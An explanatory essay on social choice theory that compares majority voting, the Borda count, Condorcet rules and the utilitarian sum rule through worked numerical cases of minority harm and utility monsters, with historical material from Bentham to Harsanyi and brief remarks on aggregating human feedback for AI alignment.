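# Majority preference, minority harm and utility monsters in the aggregation of values

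## The question, the terms and one worked case

The aggregation of values means combining what many people want, or how well they fare, into one ranking of outcomes or one choice. Elections do this with votes, and welfare economists do it with estimates of how a policy affects each person. Social choice theory is the study of such procedures. Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda founded the field in eighteenth-century France, and the economist Kenneth Arrow gave it its modern form in 1951.

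A procedure for aggregating values can fail in two opposite ways. It can let a large majority impose a severe loss on a few people in return for a small gain, or it can let a single being with enormous stakes override everybody else. Philosophers call such a being a utility monster, after a thought experiment that Robert Nozick published in 1974. Both failures have remedies, but a remedy that stops a utility monster often silences a threatened minority too, because both are few in number and have a great deal at stake.

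The question has mostly been studied in ethics, economics and voting theory. It also arises in AI, because developers fine-tune language models on the judgements of many people who disagree. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) points out that training one model on these judgements already aggregates them, in a way that is hard to inspect.

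### What goes into an aggregation rule and what comes out

In *Social Choice Theory*, List (2013) defines an aggregation rule as a function that takes a profile, which is a list with one entry for each individual, and returns one decision for the group. With two options, List writes a vote for one option as 1 and a vote for the other as -1. Majority rule adds up the votes. A positive total selects the option marked 1, a negative total selects the option marked -1, and a total of zero is a tie. Dictatorship is also an aggregation rule, since it copies the vote of one fixed person. The definition is broad enough to allow 6,561 different rules for just three voters and two options, because each of the eight possible profiles can lead to either option or to a tie.

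The choice of voting rule matters even when the ballots are the same. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options, A, B and C. Four voters rank them ABC, four ACB, nine BCA, four CAB and two CBA. The Borda count, which awards two points for a top place and one for a middle place, puts C first, then B, then A. Instant runoff, which drops the option with the fewest top places and recounts, gives the reverse order. Ranked pairs, which uses head-to-head majorities and discards the narrowest one when they form a cycle, puts B first, then C, then A.

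All of those ballots contain rankings, which record the order in which a person places the options but not the distances between them. A mild preference and a desperate one therefore look the same. A measured utility is a number attached to each option, and the sizes of the gaps between one person's numbers are meaningful, so a move from 2 to 10 is eight times as large as a move from 10 to 11. Economists call rankings ordinal and measured utilities cardinal. A ranking can always be derived from a set of utilities, but not the other way round.

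The word "utility" has two uses that are easily confused. It can mean welfare, which is how good an outcome is for a person, or the strength of that person's preference. Someone may strongly want a distant forest to survive even though its survival would do little for their own life. Hausman (1995), in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, argues that comparing how far the world matches two people's preferences is not the same as comparing how well off they are. Welfare also has rival definitions, which List separates into pleasure and pain, the satisfaction of desires, and the possession of objective goods such as health.

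### The worked case

One example illustrates most of these distinctions. In it, utility means welfare, one unit is the same amount for everyone, and each person votes for the option that gives them more utility.

A hundred people choose between two options, Q and H. Under Q, everyone has utility 10. Under H, 90 people rise to 11 and the other 10 fall to 2. Majority voting picks H by 90 to 10. The sum rule, the utilitarian rule that picks the outcome with the greatest total utility, also picks H, because 90 × 11 plus 10 × 2 comes to 1,010, against 1,000 under Q. The majority gain one unit each, for a total of 90, and the minority lose eight units each, for a total of 80.

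Suppose H instead takes the ten down to -10, a level at which their lives contain more bad than good. The vote is still 90 to 10, but the total under H drops to 890, so the sum rule switches to Q. The sum rule favors Q whenever H leaves each of the ten below 1, and the totals are equal at exactly 1. Majority voting favors H however far the ten fall. Even at -1,000 the count would be 90 to 10, because the ballots of the ten record only that they prefer Q.

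Majority voting and adding up utilities select the same option when every voter has an equal stake in the decision. List sets out a utilitarian argument for majority rule that gives every voter a utility of 1 when the decision matches their vote and 0 when it does not. The total utility of a decision is then the number of people who voted for it, so the majority's choice must have the larger total. This argument does not apply to the worked case, where the stakes are unequal.

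### Comparing one person's gain with another's loss

The sums above, unlike the vote, depend on the assumption that a unit of utility for one of the ninety equals a unit for one of the ten. If we measure the ten on a scale with units half the size, then in the original version of the case Q gives each of them 20 and H gives each of them 4. Their preferences and the proportions among their own gains and losses stay the same. But the total is now 1,100 under Q and 1,030 under H, so the change of unit alone switches the group's decision under the sum rule from H to Q.

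Shifting a scale, by contrast, does no harm. If the ten each score 50 more under both options, both totals rise by 500 and the gap of ten units stays where it was. So the sum rule requires comparable units, not comparable levels, and List keeps three kinds of comparison apart accordingly:

- A level comparison states that person i under option x is at least as well off as person j under option y.
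- A unit comparison states the ratio of one person's gain or loss to another's. In the original worked case, a move from Q to H costs each of the ten eight times what it brings each of the ninety.
- A zero comparison states whether a person is above, at or below a fixed line, such as the line between a life with more good in it and a life with more bad.

To apply a rule that favours the worst-off person, we have to compare people's welfare levels to identify who that person is. A rule that counts the people below a poverty line needs only "zero comparisons", meaning comparisons of each person's welfare with a common zero point, which here is the line itself.

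Many economists have denied that any of this is legitimate. Sen (1999), in *The Possibility of Social Choice*, recounts how economists in the 1930s came to accept Lionel Robbins's argument that comparisons of utility between people had no scientific basis because "every mind is inscrutable to every other mind". They then tried to judge social outcomes using only each person's ranking of them, which Sen observes is analytically much like using votes. The Nobel Prize's *Press release* on Sen's 1998 award notes that this restriction ruled out saying anything worthwhile about inequality.

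It also led to Arrow's impossibility theorem. Arrow proved that with three or more options, no rule based on rankings can meet four mild conditions: it yields a consistent ordering for every possible set of individual rankings, it respects unanimous preferences, its verdict on two options depends only on how people rank those two, and nobody is a dictator. According to List, the impossibility persists even if each person's utility is measured, as long as the measurements can't be compared between people, and it disappears once levels, units or zero points are comparable. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, regard this richer information as the most promising way out of Arrow's result. This does not show that every collective choice needs comparisons of welfare. *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?* (2023) treats that claim as refuted on a narrow reading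 and defends it only on a broader one.

List (2002), in *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*, concedes much of Robbins's point about comparing utility between people. Observers can see what people choose and how they react, but the same observations fit both a theory on which the ten feel everything at normal strength and one on which they feel everything twice as strongly. List compares this to translation, where rival ways of assigning meanings to a foreign speaker's words may fit all the speaker's behaviour, and long-standing conventions settle which one to use. List argues that an added assumption can likewise settle the choice between theories of utility. The assumption might be that some observable sign has a fixed link to utility, so that the same physical reaction indicates the same amount of pain in anyone. Or it might give moral significance to certain states,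 for instance by treating everyone's best outcome as equally good for the person who gets it.

Any assumption about how to compare different people's utilities is a choice, and it partly decides who wins. One such choice is normalisation, which rescales everyone's utilities to a common range or spread. List's *Social Choice Theory* adds that comparisons of private feelings are harder to defend than comparisons of satisfied desires or objective goods.

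### The monster case

In Q, 100 people are at 10. We now add one more person, M, who is also at 10. A new option would raise M by 100, to 110, and lower each of the others by 0.9, to 9.1. The total would rise from 1,010 to 1,020, so the sum rule selects the option, although the vote would be 100 to 1 against it.

One such trade leaves the hundred only a little worse off. But if the trade remains available at the same rate, the sum rule selects it every time. After eleven rounds the hundred are at 0.1 and M is at 1,110, and a twelfth round would push everyone but M below zero and still raise the total.

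| Choice | Vote | Total utility | Majority voting picks | Sum rule picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q, or H with the ten at 2 | 90 to 10 for H | Q 1,000; H 1,010 | H | H |
| Q, or H with the ten at -10 | 90 to 10 for H | Q 1,000; H 890 | H | Q |
| No change, or M's gain | 100 to 1 against the gain | No change 1,010; gain 1,020 | No change | M's gain |

M is a mild example of Nozick's utility monster. A positive utility monster gains so much from resources or from other people's sacrifices that it gets everything under the sum rule. Chappell's *Negative Utility Monsters* introduces a counterpart, the negative utility monster, whose suffering or distress at what others do is so great that relieving it outweighs everyone else's interests.

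The monster is possible only if utilities can be measured and compared. Barta (2021), in *A Bestiary of Utility Monsters*, quotes Hausman's remark that it is impossible with only ordinal utilities. In the worked case, M has just one vote on a ballot, so refusing all comparison of utilities would remove the problem of M. It would also remove the only protection the ten had when H threatened to bring them to -10, because their ballots would be the same if H brought them to 9.9. A rule that takes no account of strength of feeling ignores a minority's severe loss, but counting strength of feeling without limit can let one being control the outcome. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* describes both dangers for a hypothetical AI that takes its goals from billions of people. Under one rule, a 51% majority that barely cares can have the other 49% hurt, and under another, a single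 person with an extreme utility function outvotes everyone.

One possible compromise is a rule that adds up gains and losses but counts no individual's gain or loss beyond 50 units. The ten who would fall from 10 to -10 lose 20 each, which is under the limit, so their combined loss of 200 still outweighs the majority's gain of 90. M's gain counts as only 50, which is less than the combined loss of 90. In both cases the rule gives the result that most people would want.

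The same problem arises when the minority is a single person. Suppose a hundred people gain 0.9 each while one victim falls from 10 to -90. The plain sum rule rejects this because the loss of 100 exceeds the total gain of 90. With the limit, the victim's loss counts as only 50, so the rule approves the sacrifice. The victim has exactly as much at stake as M had, against the same number of people with the same small stakes. A rule that uses only the sizes of gains and losses must therefore favour both or neither. To protect the victim and still refuse M, a rule would have to use some further fact, such as that M starts out comfortable and would become more so, while the victim would end in misery.

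## Why majority voting lets most people harm a few

In the worked case, H wins by 90 to 10 no matter how much it harms the ten. A different voting procedure could prevent this only by violating at least one of a few modest requirements of fairness, because majority voting is the only procedure that satisfies them all when there are two options.

### May's theorem

The mathematician Kenneth May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, proved that majority voting is the only rule for choosing between two options that meets four conditions. In the setup Hansen (2009) describes in *Kenneth O. May*, each voter reports 1 for option x or -1 for option y, as in List's version of majority rule, or 0 if indifferent. A rule turns the list of reports into a group decision of 1, -1 or 0, where 0 means a tie.

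The four conditions are:

- Decisiveness: the rule gives exactly one result for every possible list of reports.
- Anonymity: only the numbers of 1s, 0s and -1s matter, so if two voters swap ballots the result stays the same.
- Neutrality: if every voter reverses their preference, the result reverses too.
- Positive responsiveness: if x is winning or tied, and one voter shifts towards x while nobody else changes, then x wins.

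The proof first shows that equal numbers of supporters always produce a tie. Suppose three voters favour x and three favour y. If all six reverse their votes, the count is still three against three, so the result stays the same by anonymity. But it must also reverse by neutrality, and only a tie is unchanged by reversal. Now suppose x has more supporters than y. If the surplus supporters had started out indifferent, the result would have been a tie. When the first of them switches to x, positive responsiveness makes x the winner, and x keeps winning as the others follow. The same reasoning holds for y by neutrality.

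A ballot has only three possible values, so it cannot record the size of a loss, even before any of these conditions is applied. The conditions then rule out indirect ways of helping the ten in the worked case. Anonymity rules out giving them extra votes. Neutrality rules out favouring Q because it is the status quo. Neutrality and positive responsiveness together rule out requiring more than a bare majority, because a supermajority threshold must violate one of them.

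Relaxing anonymity would not restore the missing information about stakes. If each of the ten had ten votes, they would defeat H by 100 to 90, but they would do so even if H harmed each of them by only 0.1 and benefited each of the ninety by 50. The extra votes stay with the same people while the stakes change from one question to the next, so a rule based on votes alone can't distinguish cases where the ten need protection from cases where they are merely getting their way.

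### The Condorcet criterion and the 51% case

With three or more options, voting theorists often judge a rule by the Condorcet criterion, which requires the rule to choose the option that would beat each of the others in a head-to-head majority vote, if there is one. Sometimes no such option exists. If three voters rank the options ABC, BCA and CAB, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each time by two votes to one. Rules that meet the criterion differ in how they handle these cycles.

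*A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, which Thomas Cederborg published in January 2025, applies the Condorcet criterion to a solid majority, meaning one whose members agree on every question put to the rule. Suppose 51 of 100 people would mildly prefer that the other 49 be hurt. All 51 rank that outcome first, so it beats any alternative in a head-to-head contest with 51 votes. Every rule that meets the criterion must therefore select it.

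Adding compromises does not protect the minority. An option that gave the majority almost everything they wanted and spared the minority would still lose to P by 51 to 49. If the 51 always prefer more harm to less, each more severe version of P beats the milder one, and the rule selects the worst treatment on offer. A voting cycle cannot save the minority either, because the same 51 people decide every vote and share a consistent ranking. Suppose P gives each of the 51 people 0.01 units of welfare and takes 100 units from each of the 49. The majority then gain about half a unit in total, while the minority lose 4,900.

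A rule that fails the Condorcet criterion does not necessarily protect the minority any better. Instant runoff fails it, yet it would elect P in the first round, since P has more than half of the first places. The Borda count also fails it, but can reject P. Let Q be the option of leaving the 49 alone, and R a third option. If the 51 rank the options PQR and the 49 rank them QRP, the Borda scores are 102 for P, 149 for Q and 49 for R. Q wins because the 51 placed it second, the 49 placed P last, and the Borda count treats a gap of two places as larger than a gap of one.

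That protection can fail if the 51 pretend to like Q least and submit PRQ. The scores then become 102 for P, 100 for R and 98 for Q, so P wins unless the 49 change their ballots in response. The protection also requires R to be an option. With only P and Q available, the Borda count is the same as majority voting, as May's theorem requires. The distance between two options in a ranking is also a poor measure of harm, because it grows when someone adds options between them and stays the same when the harm gets worse.

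### Bentham's second thoughts about "the greatest number"

Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher most closely associated with the origins of modern utilitarianism, considered an almost identical case near the end of his life. In 1776, he had made "the greatest happiness of the greatest number" the measure of right and wrong (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Jeremy Bentham*, 2015). The slogan combines two aims, producing the most happiness and favouring the larger group, and these can conflict.

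For a long time Bentham thought the reference to numbers was needed. In *The Greatest Happiness of the Greatest Number*, he argues that a government could aim at the greatest happiness of everyone if nobody's happiness ever came at another's expense. But people do compete, and he gives the example of a house with two occupants and so little food for the month that one can survive only if the other dies. He concluded that in such cases a government had to aim at the greatest happiness of the greatest number. Burns, in *Happiness and Utility*, dates this passage to August 1822.

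By the summer of 1829 Bentham had changed his mind about the phrase "the greatest number". In an essay meant for the *Westminster Review*, he wrote that some years earlier he had found reason to discard "this appendage". He argued that if one divides any community into a majority and a minority and ignores the minority's feelings, the community's total happiness goes down. Burns reports that Bentham's examples were the Catholics of Great Britain and the Protestants of Ireland, either of whom the local majority could apparently enslave under the "greatest number" principle. From then on he wanted to speak only of "the greatest happiness principle".

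*Classical Utilitarianism from Hume to Mill* (Rosen, 2003) quotes Bentham's arithmetical example from the same essay. Bentham imagines a majority of 2,001 and a minority of 2,000, with happiness divided equally among all 4,001. He then takes the minority's shares and divides them among the majority. In a second version, everyone starts out free, independent and equally rich. The 2,000 then become slaves, and the majority divide them and their property among themselves. Bentham asks whether the happiness of the 4,001 as a whole has increased, and replies that "the question answers itself".

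If happiness could pass from one person to another without loss, the total would not change. The total must fall because what the 2,000 give up is worth more to them than to the people who receive it. Bentham's reason is that a person can hold more unhappiness than happiness in any stretch of time. Rosen finds this not entirely clear, but it seems to mean that slavery can lower the slaves' happiness more than it can raise the masters'.

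Bentham gave a clearer reason, which economists now call diminishing returns. In *Pannomial Fragments*, he wrote that each extra portion of wealth adds less happiness than the one before, and he doubted that ten thousand times the wealth would bring even twice the happiness. So if one of two equally wealthy people takes part of the other's fortune, the loser loses more happiness than the taker gains.

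A made-up formula shows how large the effect can be. Suppose happiness is the square root of wealth and each of the 4,001 people starts with a wealth of 100. Everyone then has a happiness of 10, and the total is 40,010. After the majority take everything, each of them has a wealth of almost 200 and a happiness of about 14.1, while the 2,000 have nothing. The total falls to about 28,300, because the majority have almost doubled their wealth but their happiness has risen by only about two-fifths.

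This argument protects a minority only when harming it would lower total happiness. It does not protect a rich minority, because the same axioms imply that moving wealth from the very rich to the very poor usually raises total happiness. Bentham did not recommend full equality, but this was because he thought a general levelling would alarm everyone who owned anything and remove the motive to work. The argument does not help the ten in the worked case either. Their losses and the majority's gains are measured in utility, so the figures already include any diminishing returns, and the sum rule still picks H.

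In *Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, Bentham offers a separate axiom for majorities moved by hatred. He claims that the suffering of a person hurt out of enmity is greater than the gratification that hurting them produces. This is plausible for one attacker and one victim, but it leaves open whether the suffering is still greater when thousands of people each take a little pleasure in it.

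Scholars disagree about how much protection for minorities Bentham meant to build into the principle. Rosen reads him as seeking an equal distribution of happiness, with "the greatest number" as a fallback where equality is impossible. *Bentham's Equality-Sensitive Utilitarianism* (2009) extends that reading and holds that he would not have sacrificed anyone's fundamental interests for a larger total. Gustafsson (2018), in *Bentham’s Binary Form of Maximizing Utilitarianism*, treats him as a maximiser. If Gustafsson is right, the minority's safety depends on how much each person gains or loses.

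### Madison, Tocqueville and Mill

Bentham came to the problem through arithmetic, but others had already reached it by thinking about government. James Madison, one of the main designers of the United States constitution, discussed it in *Federalist* No. 10 (1787), where he defined a faction as a group of citizens who share a passion or interest opposed to the rights of others or to the good of the whole community. A minority faction is a nuisance that the other citizens can outvote, but a majority faction controls the vote.

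Madison's remedy was a large republic, with so many different interests that a majority would rarely share a motive for oppressing anybody. If it did, its members would find it hard to discover one another and act together. This remedy depends on solid majorities being rare, so it offers little to a minority that faces one.

Alexis de Tocqueville, a French aristocrat who toured the United States in the early 1830s, argued in *Democracy in America* (1835) that a majority with absolute power may abuse it just as a single person may, because a majority acts towards a minority much as one individual acts towards another. He saw little recourse for an American wronged by the majority, since public opinion is the majority's opinion, the legislature represents the majority, and juries are drawn from it. For example, free Black men in Pennsylvania had a legal right to vote but stayed away from the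 polls for fear of mistreatment. He was told that the magistrates did not feel strong enough to protect them against the prejudice of the majority.

John Stuart Mill borrowed the phrase "tyranny of the majority" and broadened its meaning. In *On Liberty* (1859) he argued that a majority can oppress people without passing any law, through disapproval and pressure to conform, and that this is often harder to escape than legal punishment. Rosen traces Mill's interest in the subject to his reading of Tocqueville. Mill had already complained in 1838 that Bentham's planned constitution would place the people under the "absolute authority of the majority of themselves".

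Rosen thinks the complaint rests on a misreading of Bentham. In Bentham's scheme, voters choose and dismiss their rulers but do not rule. He regarded every government, including democracies, as rule by a few over the many, and he wanted the many to be able to keep those few under control. This is a good answer to the charge that he wanted mass meetings to govern, but it is less reassuring for a minority whom most voters are happy to see harmed, because officials who need those voters' support have little reason to prevent the harm.

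### What holds majorities back

Majorities have often been able to take everything from minorities but have not done so. One explanation is that most majorities are temporary. Suppose three people, A, B and C, divide 100 pounds by majority vote. A and B can agree to take 50 each and leave C nothing. But C can then offer B 60 and keep 40, after which A can offer C an even split that leaves B nothing. Every division can lose to another one. In 1976 the political scientist Richard McKelvey proved a general version of this result. He showed that when policies vary along several dimensions, usually no option beats all the others, and a suitable series of votes can lead from almost any policy to any other.

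Nicholas Miller argued in *Pluralism and Social Choice* (1983) that this instability, which political scientists often treat as a defect of majority rule, also has a benefit. The losers of one vote can hope to break up the winning coalition before the next, so they have a reason to accept defeat, and the winners have a reason not to make enemies of people they may soon need. Delegates who bargain over many issues at once can also break up a winning coalition. But this works only if some members of the majority can be tempted away, and in a solid majority none can.

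A minority's ability to resist can also restrain the majority. Rosen describes Bentham's comments on the Greek constitution of 1822, which excluded Muslims and Jews from citizenship. Bentham thought the exclusion might be unavoidable for the moment but harmed both sides, since the excluded lived with indignity and the danger of attack, and their oppressors could never feel safe from rebellion. He proposed that Greeks train with muskets while Turks keep swords and pistols, so that Turks could defend themselves but not threaten the new state. Turks might also receive the vote, with a higher voting age if they began to outnumber Greeks in too many districts. These proposals were far from equal treatment, but they show that he did not expect goodwill alone to keep the minority safe.

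Members of a majority may also worry that they could be harmed next. Philosophers have asked whether a utilitarian sheriff should execute an innocent person to prevent a deadly riot. Rosen argues that Bentham would have refused, because a society that executes one scapegoat may pick anyone as the next, so nobody could feel secure. This argument is weaker when the victims belong to a group that most voters will never join, such as a racial minority, because those voters can feel fairly sure that they will not be next.

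Courts can overrule a majority. In 1964 about 65% of California's voters approved Proposition 14, which cancelled the state's protection against racial discrimination in housing. The US Supreme Court held it unconstitutional in 1967. In 1992 about 53% of Colorado's voters approved Amendment 2, which barred laws protecting gay people from discrimination, and the Court struck it down in 1996. Both measures would have stood if the vote had been final.

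### What happened when voters decided directly

Barbara Gamble's *Putting Civil Rights to a Popular Vote* (1997) collected 74 US state and local ballot measures from roughly three decades. They concerned housing and public accommodations for racial minorities, school desegregation, gay rights, official-English laws and AIDS policy. The side that wanted to restrict civil rights won 78% of them, although voters approve only about a third of ballot measures in general.

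Gamble's figures come from measures that somebody chose to put on a ballot. Campaigners don't usually spend money on a proposal they expect to lose, so a high success rate need not mean that voters would restrict most rights if asked. Gamble also had no matching set of cases in which legislators decided the same questions, though some of her measures offer a partial comparison because they repealed protections that elected representatives had already passed.

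Todd Donovan and Shaun Bowler replied in *Direct Democracy and Minority Rights* (1998) that the size of the electorate matters. Measures against gay rights did better in small local electorates than in statewide votes, roughly as Madison would have predicted. In *Does the Popular Vote Destroy Civil Rights?* (1998), Bruno Frey and Lorenz Goette found that voters in Switzerland, where referendums are routine, had rejected most proposals to restrict civil rights. Zoltan Hajnal, Elisabeth Gerber and Hugh Louch used California exit polls in *Minorities and Direct Legislation* (2002). They found that most Black, Latino and Asian American voters were usually on the winning side across all the propositions studied, but that Latino voters in particular did much worse on the few measures aimed at minorities.

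These findings are more compatible than their titles suggest. Members of a minority also vote on taxes, schools and bonds, and they often win. An average over all ballot questions can therefore look fair even if the minority loses the few votes that matter most to it. Like the ballot itself, a count of wins and losses doesn't record how much is at stake for each voter.

The best evidence on whether direct voting itself matters also comes from Switzerland, where many municipalities used to decide by popular vote whether individual immigrants could become citizens. In *Who Gets a Swiss Passport?* (2013), Jens Hainmueller and Dominik Hangartner compared applicants using the descriptions voters received before each vote. The share of "no" votes was about 40% higher for people from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia than for similar applicants from richer countries in northern and western Europe.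 Country of origin affected the results more than language skills, integration or economic circumstances.

In 2003 Switzerland's Federal Court ruled that municipalities could not reject a citizenship application without giving reasons. Voters in a secret ballot don't give reasons, so many municipalities had to hand the decisions to elected councils. In *Does Direct Democracy Hurt Immigrant Minorities?* (2019), Hainmueller and Hangartner used this change as a natural experiment, following about 1,400 municipalities from 1991 to 2009. Naturalisation rates rose by about 60% once politicians made the decisions instead of voters. The increase was larger for more marginalised groups and in places where voters were more hostile to foreigners.

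This is stronger evidence than Gamble's, because a court forced the same towns to switch from one method to the other. It does not show that politicians are more tolerant than voters. Councillors had to justify a refusal, and a rejected applicant could challenge it in court, whereas a voter could refuse anybody for any reason without consequences. Hainmueller and Hangartner think this difference explains the result, and they found larger effects where judicial review was more prominent.

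### When a decision is final and costs nothing to enforce

Most of these restraints depend on features of ordinary politics that a collective decision may lack. A coalition can break up, and its members have reason to fear being the next victims, only if there will be another vote. Courts need time to intervene and enough power to enforce their orders. Resistance deters a majority only if the majority must rely on people who can refuse to cooperate or fight back.

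If a single decision settles everything permanently, there is no prospect of a new coalition or a later reversal in court. If enforcement takes no effort, the minority can no longer make oppression hard to sustain. Both conditions hold in Cederborg's example because its hypothetical AI is powerful enough to carry out whatever its aggregation rule selects. The 51 would not have to police the 49, live in fear of them or ask for their help again.

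The minority's only remaining protection is the majority's conscience. If enough of the 51 care about the other 49, they will not rank P first, and the Condorcet criterion will no longer require it. Two people changing sides would defeat P by 51 to 49. With a majority of 90, as in the worked case, 41 would have to change sides.

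## Why adding up everyone's utility does not rule it out

The sum rule rejects the harm in Cederborg's 51% case, because the minority lose far more than the majority gain, but it still selects H in the worked case. An obvious objection is that adding is the wrong way to combine people's interests, and the early utilitarians offered little argument against it. Greaves observes in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that Bentham told his readers to sum the good and bad effects on each person but never explained why.

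The economist John Harsanyi gave the missing argument in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). His premises concern risk and unanimity, and none of them involves adding utilities.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The theorem is about lotteries, meaning options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. It has three premises:

- Each individual's ranking of lotteries satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory.
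- The collective ranking of lotteries satisfies the same axioms.
- The collective follows unanimous preference. If everyone finds one lottery at least as good as another, so does the collective, and if at least one of them also strictly prefers it, the collective strictly prefers it.

The axioms require a ranking to be complete and consistent, and not to jump when probabilities change slightly. Another axiom, independence, requires that if p is better than q, then a 30% chance of p with a 70% chance of r is better than a 30% chance of q with a 70% chance of r, whatever r is. Anyone whose ranking meets these axioms chooses as if maximising a probability-weighted average of utilities, which economists call von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities.

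These utilities can be tested against choices. On Harsanyi's reading, saying that the fall from 10 to 2 is eight times as large as the rise from 10 to 11 means that someone at 10 would be indifferent between staying there and taking a gamble with a 1/9 chance of the fall and an 8/9 chance of the rise.

From the three premises it follows that collective utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities:

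W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ

Here uᵢ is the utility of person i, and aᵢ is a positive number, the weight of that person.

In the worked case, premises about risk can settle a question about distribution. Suppose an official draws the ten losers by lot from the hundred. Each person then has a 90% chance of 11 and a 10% chance of 2, for an expected utility of 10.1. Q gives everyone 10 for certain, so all hundred prefer the draw, and the collective must prefer it too. Assume also that the collective is indifferent to which ten people lose. Every result of the draw is then equally good, and by the independence axiom a lottery among equally good results is as good as any one of them. H is one of those results, so it is as good as the draw and therefore better than Q.

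Harsanyi gave a second argument for the sum, based on what a rational observer would choose with an equal chance of being anyone in the society. The observer faces the same 10.1 against 10 and picks H. The philosopher John Rawls imagined people in similar ignorance but argued that they would choose the option in which the worst-off person does best, which is Q. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the maximin principle serve as a basis for morality*, objected that Rawls's rule would discriminate against the legitimate needs of anyone who happened to be wealthy, healthy or talented.

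### The weights, and what the utilities measure

Harsanyi's theorem does not fix the weights on each person's utility. Its premises use each person's ranking separately, so they give no information about how one person's unit of utility compares with another's. Greaves, who defends Harsanyi on other points, accepts that Harsanyi established at most a weighted form of utilitarianism.

This gap matters for both minorities and monsters. If everyone in the worked case has a weight of 1, H wins by 90 to 80. If each of the ten has a weight of 1.2, their losses count as 96 and Q wins. The theorem also permits a weight of one thousandth for each of them, because the unanimity premise only guarantees that their weights are above zero. It also does not determine whether a monster should count a thousandfold. A person with ordinary feelings and a weight of 1,000 would be a utility monster in practice,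 since a gain of 0.1 to that person would count as much as a gain of 100 to someone with a weight of 1.

Adding an axiom of anonymity, under which collective preferences cannot depend on who is who, would make the weights equal. But equal weights have a definite meaning only if everyone's utility is on a common scale, which requires a normalisation or some other assumption.

Amartya Sen and the economist John Weymark raised a different difficulty, which is that von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities represent how people rank gambles and need not measure their welfare. Suppose the figures in the worked case measure welfare, but people are cautious about risking it, so that their von Neumann-Morgenstern utility is the square root of their welfare. Harsanyi's formula then gives about 316 for Q and 313 for H, so it ranks Q higher even though H still has more total welfare. Harsanyi's premises therefore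 do not show that a society should maximise total welfare, even if they are all true.

Greaves replies that words like "welfare" had no precise scale before decision theory. People could say that one outcome was better for them than another, but nothing settled whether one improvement was exactly twice as large as another. If she is right, Harsanyi was proposing a scale where none had existed, so he did not confuse two quantities. She thinks much of the dispute is about what words mean. Whichever side is right, whether Harsanyi's formula protects the ten depends on how cautious people are, and if they are much less cautious than the square root implies, the formula ranks H higher again.

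### Fair draws and other objections to the premises

The economist Peter Diamond attacked the second premise in 1967. His example involves one indivisible good and two people with equal claims to it. In *Fairness and risk attitudes*, Bradley and Stefánsson (2023) make the good a donated kidney. The hospital can give it to the first patient or toss a coin to decide who gets it. Either way one patient gets the kidney, and the two outcomes are equally good. The independence axiom therefore implies that the coin toss is no better than picking the first patient. Many people think the toss is better because it gives both patients a chance. Sen also objected, in 1970, that under the axiom only final outcomes matter, not how a society reaches them.

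A common answer, which the philosopher John Broome developed, is to describe the outcomes more fully. Losing a fair toss is different from being passed over, so the unfairness can count as a harm to the patient who never had a chance. The coin toss then leads to better outcomes, so preferring it is consistent with the axiom. Bradley and Stefánsson see some truth in this, but point out that it leaves open how to redescribe the outcomes, and whether anyone can do so without contradiction.

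Harsanyi replied in 1975 that valuing artificial lotteries leads to highly counterintuitive policies. Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, take his arguments seriously but defend the value of the toss. They replace the independence axiom with weaker conditions, including a strict preference for randomising between two equally good options when people disagree about which is better. The resulting formula can multiply people's expected utilities together as well as add them, as in u₁ + u₂ + u₁u₂. If the kidney is worth 1 to each patient, giving it to one outright scores 1, while the toss gives each an expected utility of one half and scores 1.25.

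Diamond's objection denies that the draw is exactly as good as each of its possible results, which the argument for H relied on. If the fairness of the draw makes it better than its results, then the draw can be better than Q while H, which singles out ten people in advance, is worse than Q. But this gives the ten only limited protection, because everyone still prefers the draw to Q, and the draw still leaves ten people at 2.

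Other critics reject the third premise. Someone who values equality for its own sake may prefer everyone having 10 to a draw that is certain to leave some people far behind, even if everyone would accept the draw. Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont object that unanimity can rest on mistaken beliefs. Two groups might both favour a contest for power because each expects to win. They cannot both be right, so their agreement is weak evidence that the contest is a good idea.

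### When many small gains outweigh a few large losses

Suppose the weights are equal and the utilities comparable. If n people each gain g and m people each lose l, the change passes the sum rule whenever ng is greater than ml. In the worked case, 10 people each lose 8, for a total loss of 80. Each beneficiary gains 1, so H needs at least 81 beneficiaries to pass, and it has 90.

A loss of any size can meet this condition if enough people benefit. If one person loses 1,000 units and each beneficiary gains a thousandth of a unit, the sacrifice goes ahead once there are more than a million beneficiaries. The monster case meets the same condition with M as the only beneficiary.

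The condition also implies that the sum rule protects large minorities fairly well but protects minorities less as they get smaller. Dividing both sides by mg gives a comparison between n/m, the number of winners per loser, and l/g, the size of each loss relative to each gain. If a bare majority of 51 faces 49 people, the rule forbids any change in which each loser loses more than about 1.04 times what each winner gains. The rule allows each member of a 10% minority to lose almost nine times what each winner gains, and each member of a 1% minority to lose almost 99 times as much.

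### The separateness of persons

Rawls (1999; first edition 1971) argues in *A Theory of Justice* that the sum rule goes wrong by treating a society as if it were one person. People often accept a loss now for a larger gain later, which is rational because the same person gets both. Utilitarians apply this reasoning to society as a whole, so how satisfaction is distributed among people matters only indirectly. Rawls concludes that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons."

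The figures in the worked case could describe a hundred days in one life. Someone could reasonably choose ninety days at 11 and ten days at 2 over a hundred days at 10, because the person who has the ten bad days also gets the ninety better ones. Under H, the ten people who lose get none of the ninety units that their losses make possible.

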